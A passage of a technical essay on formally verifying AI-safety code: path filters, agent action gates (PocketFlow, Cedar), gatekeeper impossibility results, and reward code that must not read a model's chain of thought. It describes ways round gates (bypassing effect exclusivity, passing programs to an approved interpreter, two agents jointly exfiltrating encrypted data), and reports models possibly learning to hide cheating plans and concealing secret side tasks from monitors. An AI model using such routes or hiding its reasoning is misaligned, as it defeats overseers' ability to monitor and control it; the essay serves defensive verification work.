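Each pair leads only to pairs already in the table, and the two versions agree in every row, so both versions block the same paths, whatever their length. The list of pairs serves as a loop invariant, and the tool finds it automatically. The search always ends because finitely many states form only finitely many pairs.

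A programmer might try to speed up the check further by reading the path two characters at a time and testing whether both are dots. The path "a.." splits into "a." and ".", so it passes even though it contains two dots in a row. If the tool checks shorter paths first, it returns a counterexample of three characters, because the two versions agree on all paths of one or two characters.

The method has practical limits. The pattern "the 20th character from the end is a dot" is short, but a deterministic automaton for it must track which of the last 20 characters were dots, which takes 2^20 states, or about a million. Many libraries also support backreferences, which require an earlier piece of text to appear again. Finite automata can't handle these in general, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two patterns that use them are equivalent.

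The automaton must also follow the library's rules. In many libraries, the symbol for "any character" does not match a line break, so a filter that compares the whole path with "anything, two dots, anything" misses a path with a line break before the dots. A tool that models the symbol as matching every character will wrongly report a proof that this filter is equivalent to one that catches such paths.

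An equivalence proof doesn't show that the blocked strings are the harmful ones. Both versions above allow "%2e%2e", which many web servers decode to "..", and both refuse a harmless file called "notes..txt". The problem is bigger for message blocklists. A company can prove that its new filter blocks the same 5,000 phrases as the old one, but the proof doesn't show whether any dangerous phrases are missing from the list.

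### A gate for a model that may ask for anything

Filtering the text of a path is an indirect way to control which files an agent opens. An action gate checks the request itself when the agent is about to act. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove such a gate correct for PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. Such a framework is the ordinary software that connects a language model to the outside world by carrying out the actions the model chooses.

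The proof makes no assumption about how the model chooses its actions. Moon and Varshney write the gate in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represent the model as a method with no body and a declared return type, Action. The proof must therefore hold for any value of that type at every step. This assumes even less than treating the model as an uninterpreted function, which would always return the same output for the same input. The proof therefore holds even if the model makes mistakes, is under an attacker's control, or is far more capable than any model today.

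PocketFlow's interface has four types of action, and the policy limits three kinds of event:

- the agent may read a file only if its path is under a chosen workspace folder;
- it may call a tool only if the tool is on an approved list;
- it may take another step only if it has not reached a set maximum.

### The soundness theorem

Moon and Varshney describe the gate as a state machine. In state s, the model requests action a, the gate produces an event e, and the state becomes s′. The event is what reaches the outside world, such as a file read, or "nothing" if the gate refuses the request. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true if the step is allowed.

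One such machine, the abstract machine M, is the specification, and the other, the concrete machine I, is a model of the working code. Suppose an agent may read at most three files, all inside /work. M counts the reads so far in n. If the requested path is inside /work and n is below 3, M produces the event "read" and adds 1 to n. Otherwise it produces "nothing" and leaves n unchanged. I stores the number of reads left, r, in an 8-bit variable that starts at 3 and counts down.

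The proof needs a relation R between the states of the two machines, here r = 3 − n, and a relation Q that says which events match. I refines M if three conditions hold:

- **Start.** The two starting states are related by R. Here n = 0 and r = 3.
- **Step.** Suppose s_M and s_I are related, and I responds to action a with event e_I and new state s_I′. Then M can respond to the same action with some event e_M and new state s_M′, such that the events match under Q and the new states are again related by R.
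- **Safety.** For every such pair of steps, Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′) implies Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′).

The safety condition is needed because someone could choose Q carelessly. If Q matched "nothing" in M with "read /etc/passwd" in I, a gate that leaks the password file could meet the step condition. It would fail the safety condition, because M's step obeys the policy and I's does not.

The theorem says that if M obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I obeys its policy too:

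for all actions a_0, a_1, a_2, … and all i ≥ 0, Π_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}).

The proof is by induction. The machines start in related states, and the step condition gives a matching step of M for each step of I. Since M's step obeys the policy, the safety condition implies that I's step does too.

Now suppose the programmer subtracts 1 from r after every request, including refused ones. After three reads r is 0, and the gate correctly refuses the fourth. But it then subtracts 1 again, and the 8-bit variable wraps round to 255. An agent that keeps asking can read 255 more files. The proof fails at the step condition because n is still 3 after the refusal, so r should be 0, but it is 255. A test that stopped at the first refusal would miss this bug.

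As with CompCert, the theorem says nothing about usefulness, since a gate that refused every request would also obey the policy.

### What the PocketFlow proof leaves open

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs for two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions, in four runs overall. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through an agent's workflow, while the language models used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then translated the verified gate code into Python. In tests that mixed allowed and forbidden actions, the translated gate recorded only allowed events.

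The main assumption is that every effect the agent can have passes through the gate, which Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. This is hard to satisfy in Python, where any code can normally open a file or a network connection by itself. If a developer adds a workflow step that sends a web request directly, the request bypasses the gate, and the theorem, though still true, no longer describes the system.

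The assumption holds only if the owner runs the agent in a *sandbox*, an environment in which the operating system blocks all direct access to files and networks. Moon and Varshney recommend this as a second layer of defence, but they rank sandboxes below their own method because nobody has proved common ones correct. Their example is Copy Fail, a flaw that was in the Linux kernel for nearly a decade before it was disclosed in April 2026. But if the sandbox stops the agent from bypassing the gate, the whole system is only as trustworthy as the sandbox, and proving the gate correct does not rule out flaws there.

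The policy itself can also be wrong. The theorem that Dafny checked concludes that every recorded path satisfies a condition called "StartsWith" with respect to the workspace folder. If this is a plain comparison of characters, as its name suggests, a gate with the workspace /work accepts "/workshop/plan" and "/work/../etc/passwd", the same paths that the hasty optimisation of the file gate at the start wrongly accepted. Dafny can't detect the mistake, because the gate implements the policy exactly.

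How much the policy can achieve depends on which actions the agent can take. If one approved tool runs arbitrary shell commands, a proof that the agent used only approved tools guarantees almost nothing about what it did. Moon and Varshney therefore advise framework designers to offer a few narrow actions. They also exclude properties that depend on what a message means, such as whether the agent is telling the truth.

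A gate can more easily block harmful sequences of individually harmless actions. An agent might read a confidential file, which is allowed, and then email its contents to a stranger with an approved tool. A policy that checks each action separately permits both. But Π also depends on the state, so the gate can record that the agent has read a confidential file and block all outside email from then on. The PocketFlow policy has no such rule.

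### Proofs about an empty list

A language model that writes its own specification may write one that is trivially true. Moon and Varshney took two precautions. In their normal setup, the model derived the safety property from the interface and a template, without seeing the code. Each specification then had to pass three checks before the final proof:

- the Dafny code parses and has consistent types;
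- the proof fails if someone removes its main invariant and empties its lemmas;
- the proof fails if a language model plants a plausible error in it.

The last two checks make sense because a proof that still succeeds after such damage can't have shown much, but vacuous specifications passed all three checks. The document agent records which documents it has read, and each must be on an approved list. The template had no place for documents, only for tool calls and approved tools. When the language model was not given the code, it used the tool-call list to represent documents, so Dafny proved the right property but with the documents labelled as tool calls.

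For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let the language model see the code. The model then left the list of tool calls empty, because documents are not tool calls. The safety property required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, and an empty list meets that requirement. Dafny accepted the proof, but the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

The checks missed this because they damaged only the proof, which was still needed for other things, such as showing that the step counter stays consistent. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list in the safety property can contain something, much as Alive2 checks that the preconditions can be true. This would have caught the empty list, but not the "StartsWith" problem, where the property is meaningful but too weak.

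### Cedar: a proved model and a tested engine

Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing a gate's rules. A rule might permit a support agent to call the refund tool if the amount is below $500. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean and proved properties of the model. Customers use a separate engine, written in Rust, which the developers compare with the model by differential testing on large numbers of generated rules and requests. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs and the testing 21 more.

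Dafny verifies the same code that it then translates into PocketFlow's Python gate, so the proof applies to the running program only if the translation is correct. Cedar's proofs are about a Lean model, while the program that runs is a separate engine written in Rust. This separation lets the developers write fast, conventional Rust and change it without redoing a proof, but there is no proof that the engine is equivalent to the model. Someone might build one using the approach of Aeneas, the tool that translates SymCrypt's Rust into Lean. Until then, a rare disagreement between the engine and the model could go unnoticed, although to exploit such a disagreement an attacker would have to find an input that the generated tests had missed.

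Cedar also supports equivalence proofs about the rules themselves. The language has no loops, so a tool can translate rules into a formula and use an SMT solver to check whether the new rules allow any request that the old ones refuse. An owner who tidies up 200 rules can therefore prove that the decisions stay the same. For rules that change every week, this works much better than hand-written proof scripts like SHA-384's would, because nobody has to give the solver new instructions after each edit.

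In December 2025 Amazon announced a feature for its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, that checks an agent's tool calls against Cedar rules before they reach the tool. The check runs outside the model, so a malicious prompt that changes the model's behaviour doesn't change the rules. As with PocketFlow, the check covers only calls that go through the platform's gateway.

The same feature can draft Cedar rules from descriptions in English. This is convenient, but no proof covers the language model's translation from English into rules. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck of the field in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The rate may well be higher for Cedar rules, which are simpler than planning problems,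 but someone should still read each rule.

### How many safety rules can code enforce?

A gate that can be proved correct is of little use if most safety requirements are too vague to write as rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely. Of these, 61% never specify what the agent must not do, leaving it to rely on common sense. Another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks state requirements precise enough to check.

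Hong and colleagues then studied the requirements for three kinds of agent in detail. They asked whether a *symbolic guardrail*, a check in ordinary code as opposed to another model's judgement, could enforce each one:

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
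| MedAgentBench | Managing medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks. Most of these test a tool's arguments before the call, for example to check that a customer cancelling a ticket owns it. Others make the software, not the model, prompt the user for confirmation or display a fixed message. The remaining five, all for medical records, require the gate to track the order of events or the flow of information.

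The 33 requirements that code can't enforce fall into four groups. Some concern tone, such as staying neutral. Some forbid the agent from making up information. Some prescribe the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The rest need common sense. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it, which requires a judgement about what counts as asking.

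An owner can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is provable, but it would annoy a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay". An owner can also make a prescribed conversation enforceable by splitting the work among several smaller agents, each of which can handle only one stage.

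The 74% figure applies to a favourable sample. Hong and colleagues could analyse only benchmarks with precise rules, and those all concern agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools. For a general assistant that can browse the web and run commands, nobody has a comparable list of rules to count. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one. Excluding this benchmark raises the share to 59 of 69, or 86%. The count also gives every requirement equal weight, even though a rule about tone matters less than one about whose medical record the agent may change.

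Calling a rule enforceable doesn't mean its check has been proved correct. One of the researchers wrote each check and tested it against the benchmark's data. Most of the checks are short enough to verify with a single SMT query, but the specification still needs care. For example, the ticket rule compares the user named in the request with the ticket's owner. If the model fills in both values, it can name the owner of any ticket and pass, so the gate has to take the user's identity from the login system.

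Enforcing rules in code seems to help a lot in practice. When Hong and colleagues put the rules only in the model's instructions, agents broke rules that code could enforce in 20% to 78% of tasks. A better model reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. On τ²-Bench, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with the newer GPT-5 (both since overtaken). Symbolic guardrails eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think a refusal with a clear error message prompts the agent to look for a permitted way to finish.

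In contrast, a study in the survey by Dantas and colleagues tested a safeguard on an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark. The safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, and this finding comes from a single study.

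The two results may be compatible. Suppose a safeguard has a 94% chance of stopping each unsafe attempt, independently of the others. An agent that makes ten attempts has a 46% chance of getting at least one past it. An exact check blocks the same forbidden call every time, so repeating the call doesn't help. But no exact check can stop a harmful route that the rules don't mention, and an agent that looks for a permitted way to finish its task may find one.

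### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Two papers from 2026 argue that a perfect gate is impossible to build. Both arguments rely on the undecidability of the halting problem, which also rules out a universal equivalence checker.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads a program written by an AI and decides whether it may run. Suppose the rule forbids programs to open a certain safe. One program checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It obeys the rule exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

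Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones, if each approval needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Running an unsafe program for long enough will reveal the forbidden action, but no amount of observation can show that a program will never take it.

Noninterference is harder still, because in general a gatekeeper can confirm neither that a program leaks a secret nor that it doesn't. If two runs with different secrets have published the same text so far, the next word may still differ. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped or may just be slower.

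The proof shows how to build a safe program that a given gatekeeper can't approve. The program searches for the gatekeeper's approval of itself and opens the safe if it finds that approval. A gatekeeper that approved this program would be approving an unsafe one. If the gatekeeper never approves unsafe programs, the search never succeeds and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe but unapproved. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the gatekeeper's evidence.

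This is a small loss for a safety component, because the program does nothing useful and refusing it harms nobody. The theorem allows a gate to block every unsafe program, but such a gate must also refuse some safe ones, as a translation validator does.

If programs may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that leaves the program enough time to do this is wrong. A much faster gatekeeper must therefore sometimes refuse to answer or make mistakes.

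Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, and about 1.6% of those he could classify were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. These results offer little assurance if an AI system writes the program to get past the gate, since it would not choose programs at random. A gate that blocks anything it can't prove safe does not depend on these statistics.

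Pérez-Acle also states what a gate can achieve. Let O be the set of requests that the gate must allow for the agent to do its job, P the set of all safe requests, and A the set that the gate allows. The owner needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gate only needs some set A that a program can check and that lies between the other two, so it does not have to find the exact boundary of P. Suppose an agent needs the files in /work/data, and can safely read anything in /work and a few hundred files elsewhere that nobody has listed. A gate that allows exactly the files in /work meets both conditions. Linux uses this approach for small programs that users load into its kernel. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones.

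The theorem applies only if the agent submits programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time. A PocketFlow agent submits a single typed action, such as a request to read one file. A short program can always determine whether the resolved path lies inside /work, so a gate can enforce this rule exactly, without refusing anything the rule allows. The theorem becomes relevant again if an approved tool runs code and the gate uses static analysis to decide whether to allow that code.

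Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result with a different argument. They take one dangerous program and count every program that computes the same function as dangerous. By Rice's theorem, no gate can block all of these programs and nothing else. A finite blocklist always misses some of them, because adding useless instructions to a program creates a new one that computes the same function.

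They show that a list of approved tools also fails if it includes an *interpreter*, a program that runs other programs. The agent requests only the approved interpreter and passes the dangerous program to it as data. This is a good argument against judging programs by name, but it is less of a problem for a gate that controls effects. If the interpreter runs in a sandbox and the gate must approve access to each file and network connection, the gate doesn't have to determine what the program computes.

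Their paper also covers agents with limited memory, for which safety is decidable but can still be impractical to check. Suppose the agent's context holds 100 entries, each 0 or 1. A checker that can only observe how the agent responds may need more than 2^100 observations, about 10^30, to be sure that the agent never makes a dangerous request. Reading the agent's description doesn't remove the difficulty in general. The PocketFlow proof avoids this difficulty because it covers every request the model could make, and so doesn't require predicting the agent. How hard the proof is depends on the size of the gate.

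The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper thus overstates its theorems. A gate that refuses every program blocks all the dangerous ones, and proving that is easy. Franco and Gershenson write that they rule out only complete verification, not safe agents.

Their results on groups of agents are more troubling for action gates. They prove that two agents can together compute a dangerous function even if neither requests a dangerous program. For example, one agent might encrypt a customer database, which its gate allows because the data stay inside the company. Another might then upload the encrypted file, which its gate allows because the contents look like noise. Even a perfect gate on each agent would miss this, because each gate checks only its own agent's actions. Franco and Gershenson cite a hacking incident in which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an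 unauthorised board.

If one gate checks every agent's requests, this becomes the single-agent problem again, and a conservative rule can handle it. The state s in the policy would cover the whole group, and the rule might be that once any agent has read customer data, no agent may upload anything outside the company. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers such a rule if every agent's actions pass through that gate. However, the gate also blocks many harmless uploads, and this approach doesn't work when the agents belong to different companies that don't share their logs.

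## Can reward-handling code be proved correct?

In reinforcement learning, reward-handling code runs between the model's output and the update to its weights. It splits each transcript into parts, sends some of them to graders, combines the scores into one reward, compares that reward with the rewards for other attempts, and calculates how much to raise or lower the probability of each token. A *mask*, a list of ones and zeros, marks which tokens count. Apart from the graders, many of which are language models, this is ordinary code.

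Once a filter is fixed, it treats the next message correctly, but fixing reward-handling code doesn't reverse the changes that wrong rewards have already made to the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed errors in which this code exposed the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to graders. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader marks an attempt down because the reasoning mentions a plan to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

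### How the reasoning reached the graders

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, in a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the chain of thought reached preference models, which are learned graders that score text by how much people would like it. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

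Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one mildly reassuring test, its researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model solved mathematics problems as well as before, so it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording. But the test can't show whether the model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, which is the main worry.

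Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, lists two earlier accidents of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate error had exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. Redwood guesses that many teams were writing training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

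Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 revised the figures and added newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes these estimates:

| Model | Share of training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

All of these figures are lower bounds, so the 5.1% for Mythos Preview does not contradict the earlier 8%. Anthropic admits it had believed almost all the leaks were closed, then found more.

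According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now believes that the leaks did substantial damage in Mythos Preview. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview, the model with the most exposure, was noticeably better at hiding the task from monitors that could read its reasoning. However, it was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, which may explain some of the difference.

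OpenAI found its own cases of accidental chain-of-thought grading by building a detection system and running it over past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the disclosure, which OpenAI shared before publication. In 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the language models that graded attempts had also received the reasoning. Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake when it criticised Anthropic, so evidently good intentions and a reputation for care could not replace a check.

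### How much harm did the grading do?

OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. Graders that received the reasoning gave much the same rewards as graders that did not, and a score for how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training without the error and got the same score.

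Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have raised. But the comparison of graders could not detect weak effects. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts even if neither received the reasoning. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of the verdicts, the comparison would not reveal it.

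Even a weak effect could matter if it were concentrated on one kind of reasoning. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower reward each time. Since 1.5% of all episodes were affected, that is 15 episodes in a million (the review gives a figure ten times too high). Over a very large training run, those episodes might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood Research puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

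OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured changed little. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, but noted that a rarely expressed goal might respond to training at a different speed.

All of this is an attempt to infer from the finished model how a small piece of code affected it. Proving beforehand that the reward can't depend on the reasoning would have made most of the argument unnecessary.

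### The violated rule

The rule is noninterference. Let c be the reasoning, a the answer, and R the reward that the code computes. Then

for all c, c′ and a: R(c, a) = R(c′, a).

Under this rule, two attempts that give the same answer get the same reward, even if their reasoning differs. The model normally writes a different answer after different reasoning, which the rule allows because it only compares attempts with the same answer.

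The rule says the reward must not depend on the reasoning, but the percentages above count every episode in which the reward code was given the reasoning. Suppose the reward code for an office task receives the whole transcript but only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total. The reward never depends on the reasoning, so the rule holds. Some of the episodes counted may therefore have done no harm. A preference model that reads the same transcript could break the rule, because a remark in the reasoning about cutting corners could easily lower the score it gives.

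No single run can break this rule, since a violation always consists of two runs with the same answer and different rewards. A prover therefore runs the code alongside a copy of itself, which is a special case of the relational reasoning described earlier. Take this reward function:

1. split the transcript into reasoning c and answer a
2. if a is empty, return 0
3. return grader(task, a)

The first copy receives c and a, the second c′ and a. Both take the same branch at line 2, because the branch depends only on a. The prover treats the grader at line 3 as an uninterpreted function, g, even if it is a language model with billions of weights. Both copies compute g(task, a), and equal inputs give equal outputs, so the rewards are equal. This proves the rule for any function g, so the proof still holds if the grader is replaced.

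Suppose someone changes line 3 to pass the whole transcript. The copies then compute g(task, c + a) and g(task, c′ + a), where "+" joins two texts. Because the inputs differ, the solver can choose a g that returns 1 for one and 0 for the other, and it reports a counterexample. This is a false alarm if the real grader ignores the reasoning. But nobody can prove that a learned grader ignores part of its input, so the owner should treat the alarm as real.

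Reasoning can also affect a reward without reaching a grader. Suppose the code converts the transcript to a structured format before discarding the reasoning. If the reasoning contains a stray quotation mark, the conversion fails and the code returns a reward of 0. An engineer who reads the graders' inputs will find nothing wrong, but the two-copy proof fails because one copy takes the error branch and the other doesn't.

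### Randomness and unfinished transcripts

A language-model grader often picks its words at random, so it can give two scores to the same answer. That breaks the assumption behind an uninterpreted function. The remedy is to make the random choices an explicit input, w:

for all c, c′, a and w: R(c, a, w) = R(c′, a, w).

Both copies now receive the same w, and the grader becomes g(task, a, w). The rule therefore allows two gradings of the same answer to differ, as long as the reasoning does not contribute to the difference.

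Making w explicit can expose another bug. Suppose the code draws its random numbers from one shared sequence and uses one number for each paragraph of reasoning, perhaps to sample paragraphs for a log. After three paragraphs the grader gets the fourth number, and after seven it gets the eighth. The reasoning then influences the score by changing which random number the grader gets. This is unlikely to teach a model much, since the influence has no consistent direction, but the proof will fail until someone gives the grader its own sequence.

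The split between reasoning and answer also needs a specification. Code usually finds the end of the reasoning by looking for a special marker. If the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, the marker never appears, and a badly written parser may treat the whole transcript as the answer. The rule as written doesn't cover this case, because it applies to transcripts that have already been divided correctly. The owner has to add a case for it, such as a reward of 0 for every transcript without a marker. A proof over all transcripts is especially useful here, because such fallback paths are easy to forget and rarely run.

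### When a length penalty breaks the rule

Developers often want a model to be brief. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the code subtracts 0.001 for each token in the whole transcript:

R(c, a) = 1 − 0.001 × (|c| + |a|)

where |c| and |a| are the numbers of tokens. With a 50-token answer and 100 tokens of reasoning, the reward is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. With the same answer and 900 tokens of reasoning, it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. These two runs are a counterexample to noninterference, and a solver finds one like it immediately.

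If the programmer meant to penalise only long answers, this is a bug. If the code counts only the tokens in `a`, it gives 0.95 in both runs, and the proof succeeds.

But the penalty on reasoning may be intended, since long reasoning costs money. The rule is then too strict, and the owner has to weaken it just enough. One version lets the reward depend on the length of the reasoning and nothing else:

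for all c, c′ and a: if |c| = |c′|, then R(c, a) = R(c′, a).

This still excludes a grader that reads the reasoning. It is looser than it looks, though, because it accepts code that pays a bonus for exactly 137 tokens, or one that accidentally rewards longer reasoning. It is safer to fix the form of the penalty:

R(c, a) = R₀(a) − 0.001 × |c|

where R₀ is a reward for the answer alone. The two-copy proof then applies to R₀, and an ordinary equivalence proof covers the subtraction.

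Even the intended penalty has some effect on what the reasoning contains. A sentence such as "I should check whether the user allowed this" takes about ten tokens and adds 0.01 to the penalty. If the sentence doesn't improve the answer, training will tend to remove it. A proof can confirm that the code applies the penalty the owner chose, but the owner has to decide whether shorter reasoning is worth what it leaves out.

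### From the reward to the update

Training code processes the reward further before the update, and small leaks can grow along the way. Many training methods sample several attempts at the same task and subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. In the length example, the average of 0.85 and 0.05 is 0.45, so the two attempts get +0.4 and −0.4. The update then makes the short reasoning more likely and the long reasoning less likely, although both led to the same answer.

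Some methods also divide by the group's standard deviation, so that easy and hard tasks carry similar weight. Here the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives +1 and −1. If a grader that saw some of the reasoning gives two equally good attempts 1 and 0.999, the average is 0.9995 and the standard deviation is 0.0005, so the results are again +1 and −1. The leaked reasoning changed the scores by only 0.001, but that difference determines the whole update. For a developer that normalises this way, evidence that the reasoning barely changed the scores therefore gives little assurance that it barely affected training.

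The proof should therefore cover the final weight given to each attempt in the update. It should also cover the whole group, because a leak into one attempt's reward shifts the average used to normalise the others. If every raw reward satisfies the rule, the normalised rewards do too, because the code computes them only from the raw ones.

Discarding an episode is equivalent to multiplying its contribution to training by 0. If a filter reads the reasoning and discards suspicious episodes before training, every remaining reward may obey the rule, but the model still learns only from episodes whose reasoning looked clean. Anthropic disclosed a similar practice in supervised training, where a model imitates given text. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some transcripts from earlier models. That may have been sensible, but a specification limited to rewards would not cover it.

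### Signs, masks and batches

Several other properties of this code are exact enough to prove. The most basic is that a better score never leads to a lower reward:

for all s and s′: if s ≤ s′, then R(s) ≤ R(s′).

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes a code change that accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, along with the sign of a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. The model kept writing fluent text but was now trained towards the lowest ratings. Raters had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

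Sign errors are easy to make because optimisers usually minimise a loss, so code that maximises a reward has to flip the sign. Someone tidying the code may drop the minus sign or add a second one. A proof would catch this bug, but so would a test with one good and one bad example. A proof is more useful when the sign is wrong only on a rare path, such as when every attempt in a group fails.

Another property is that masked tokens have no effect on the update. The transcript contains text that the model didn't write, such as web pages and the output of tools, and short transcripts contain padding. A common formula for the loss is

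L = (m₁ℓ₁ + … + mₙℓₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

where ℓ is each token's contribution and m is its mask, 1 or 0. To prove the property, the prover runs two copies that differ only in the contributions of masked tokens. Over the real numbers this is trivial, because 0 times anything is 0. In floating point it fails. If the model gives a padding token a probability so small that it rounds to 0, the logarithm is minus infinity, and 0 times infinity is NaN. One padding token then turns the whole loss into NaN. The code has to select the unmasked tokens instead of multiplying by the mask.

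A correct formula doesn't help if the mask is wrong. Anthropic had prepared transcripts in which the model misbehaves and then admits it, and wanted to train the model only on the admission. According to the report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, a bug gave all of the model's turns weight 1, so it learned to imitate the misbehaviour too. Afterwards it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview, at a comparable stage, to continue harmful text that someone else had written as if the model had said it. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from before that point. A proof about masked tokens would have succeeded on this code, because the mask did not cover the misbehaviour. To catch the bug, the specification would have had to state which turns get weight 1.

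Optimising reward code can introduce errors that the simple version doesn't have. The simple way to compute the total reward from each step onward, G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}, handles one episode at a time. A faster program packs several episodes into one long row. Suppose there are two episodes of two steps each, with γ = 1, where the first fails with rewards 0, 0 and the second succeeds with 0, 1. The correct totals are 0, 0 and 1, 1. If the fast program does not reset the running total at the boundary between episodes, it gets 1, 1, 1, 1, which credits the failed episode with the second episode's reward.

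The corrected formula is G_t = r_t + γ(1 − d_t)G_{t+1}, where d_t is 1 on the last step of an episode and 0 elsewhere. An equivalence proof works through both programs backwards from the end of the row and shows that their running totals match inside each episode. It covers any number of episodes of any length, and also holds exactly in floating point if the fast version adds the rewards in the same order.

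Graders that run in parallel can return scores in any order, so the code must also match each score to the right attempt. This requires noninterference between attempts, which means that, before normalisation, changing one answer must not change the reward for another. Swapped scores are hard to notice during training because they leave the average reward unchanged.

### Scanning, swapping and proving

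Most of these checks have a substitute that takes less work. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes contain reasoning, a reader who knows what to look for has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing none. If 0.01% contain it, as in the earlier Opus 4.6 error, the reader has only a 1% chance of finding one.

Redwood Research also proposes a swap test, which changes only the reasoning in sampled transcripts and checks whether the reward changes. This applies the two-copy method to concrete inputs, or equivalently, uses differential testing to compare a program with itself. Redwood estimates that a process of this general kind would take a couple of person-weeks to set up, far less than the proofs in cryptography required.

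The swap test can miss a path that only unusual reasoning triggers, such as reasoning that contains the stray quotation mark, and a random grader adds noise to the results. If two gradings of the same text disagree 3% of the time, it takes about 5,000 comparisons of each kind to detect a rise to 4% reliably, and over 400,000 to detect a rise to 3.1%. Fixing the grader's random choices and using bitwise-reproducible arithmetic removes the noise, so a single difference is enough to show that a path exists. A proof establishes whether any path exists, however weak its effect.

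Automated scanning of the kind OpenAI built has the practical advantage of examining what actually ran. A large training run draws on many separately written tasks, whose reward code calls outside programs and other models. Translating all of this into logic would be a huge job, and the code changes constantly. A scanner can cover everything with little effort, including past runs, for which a new proof would come too late.

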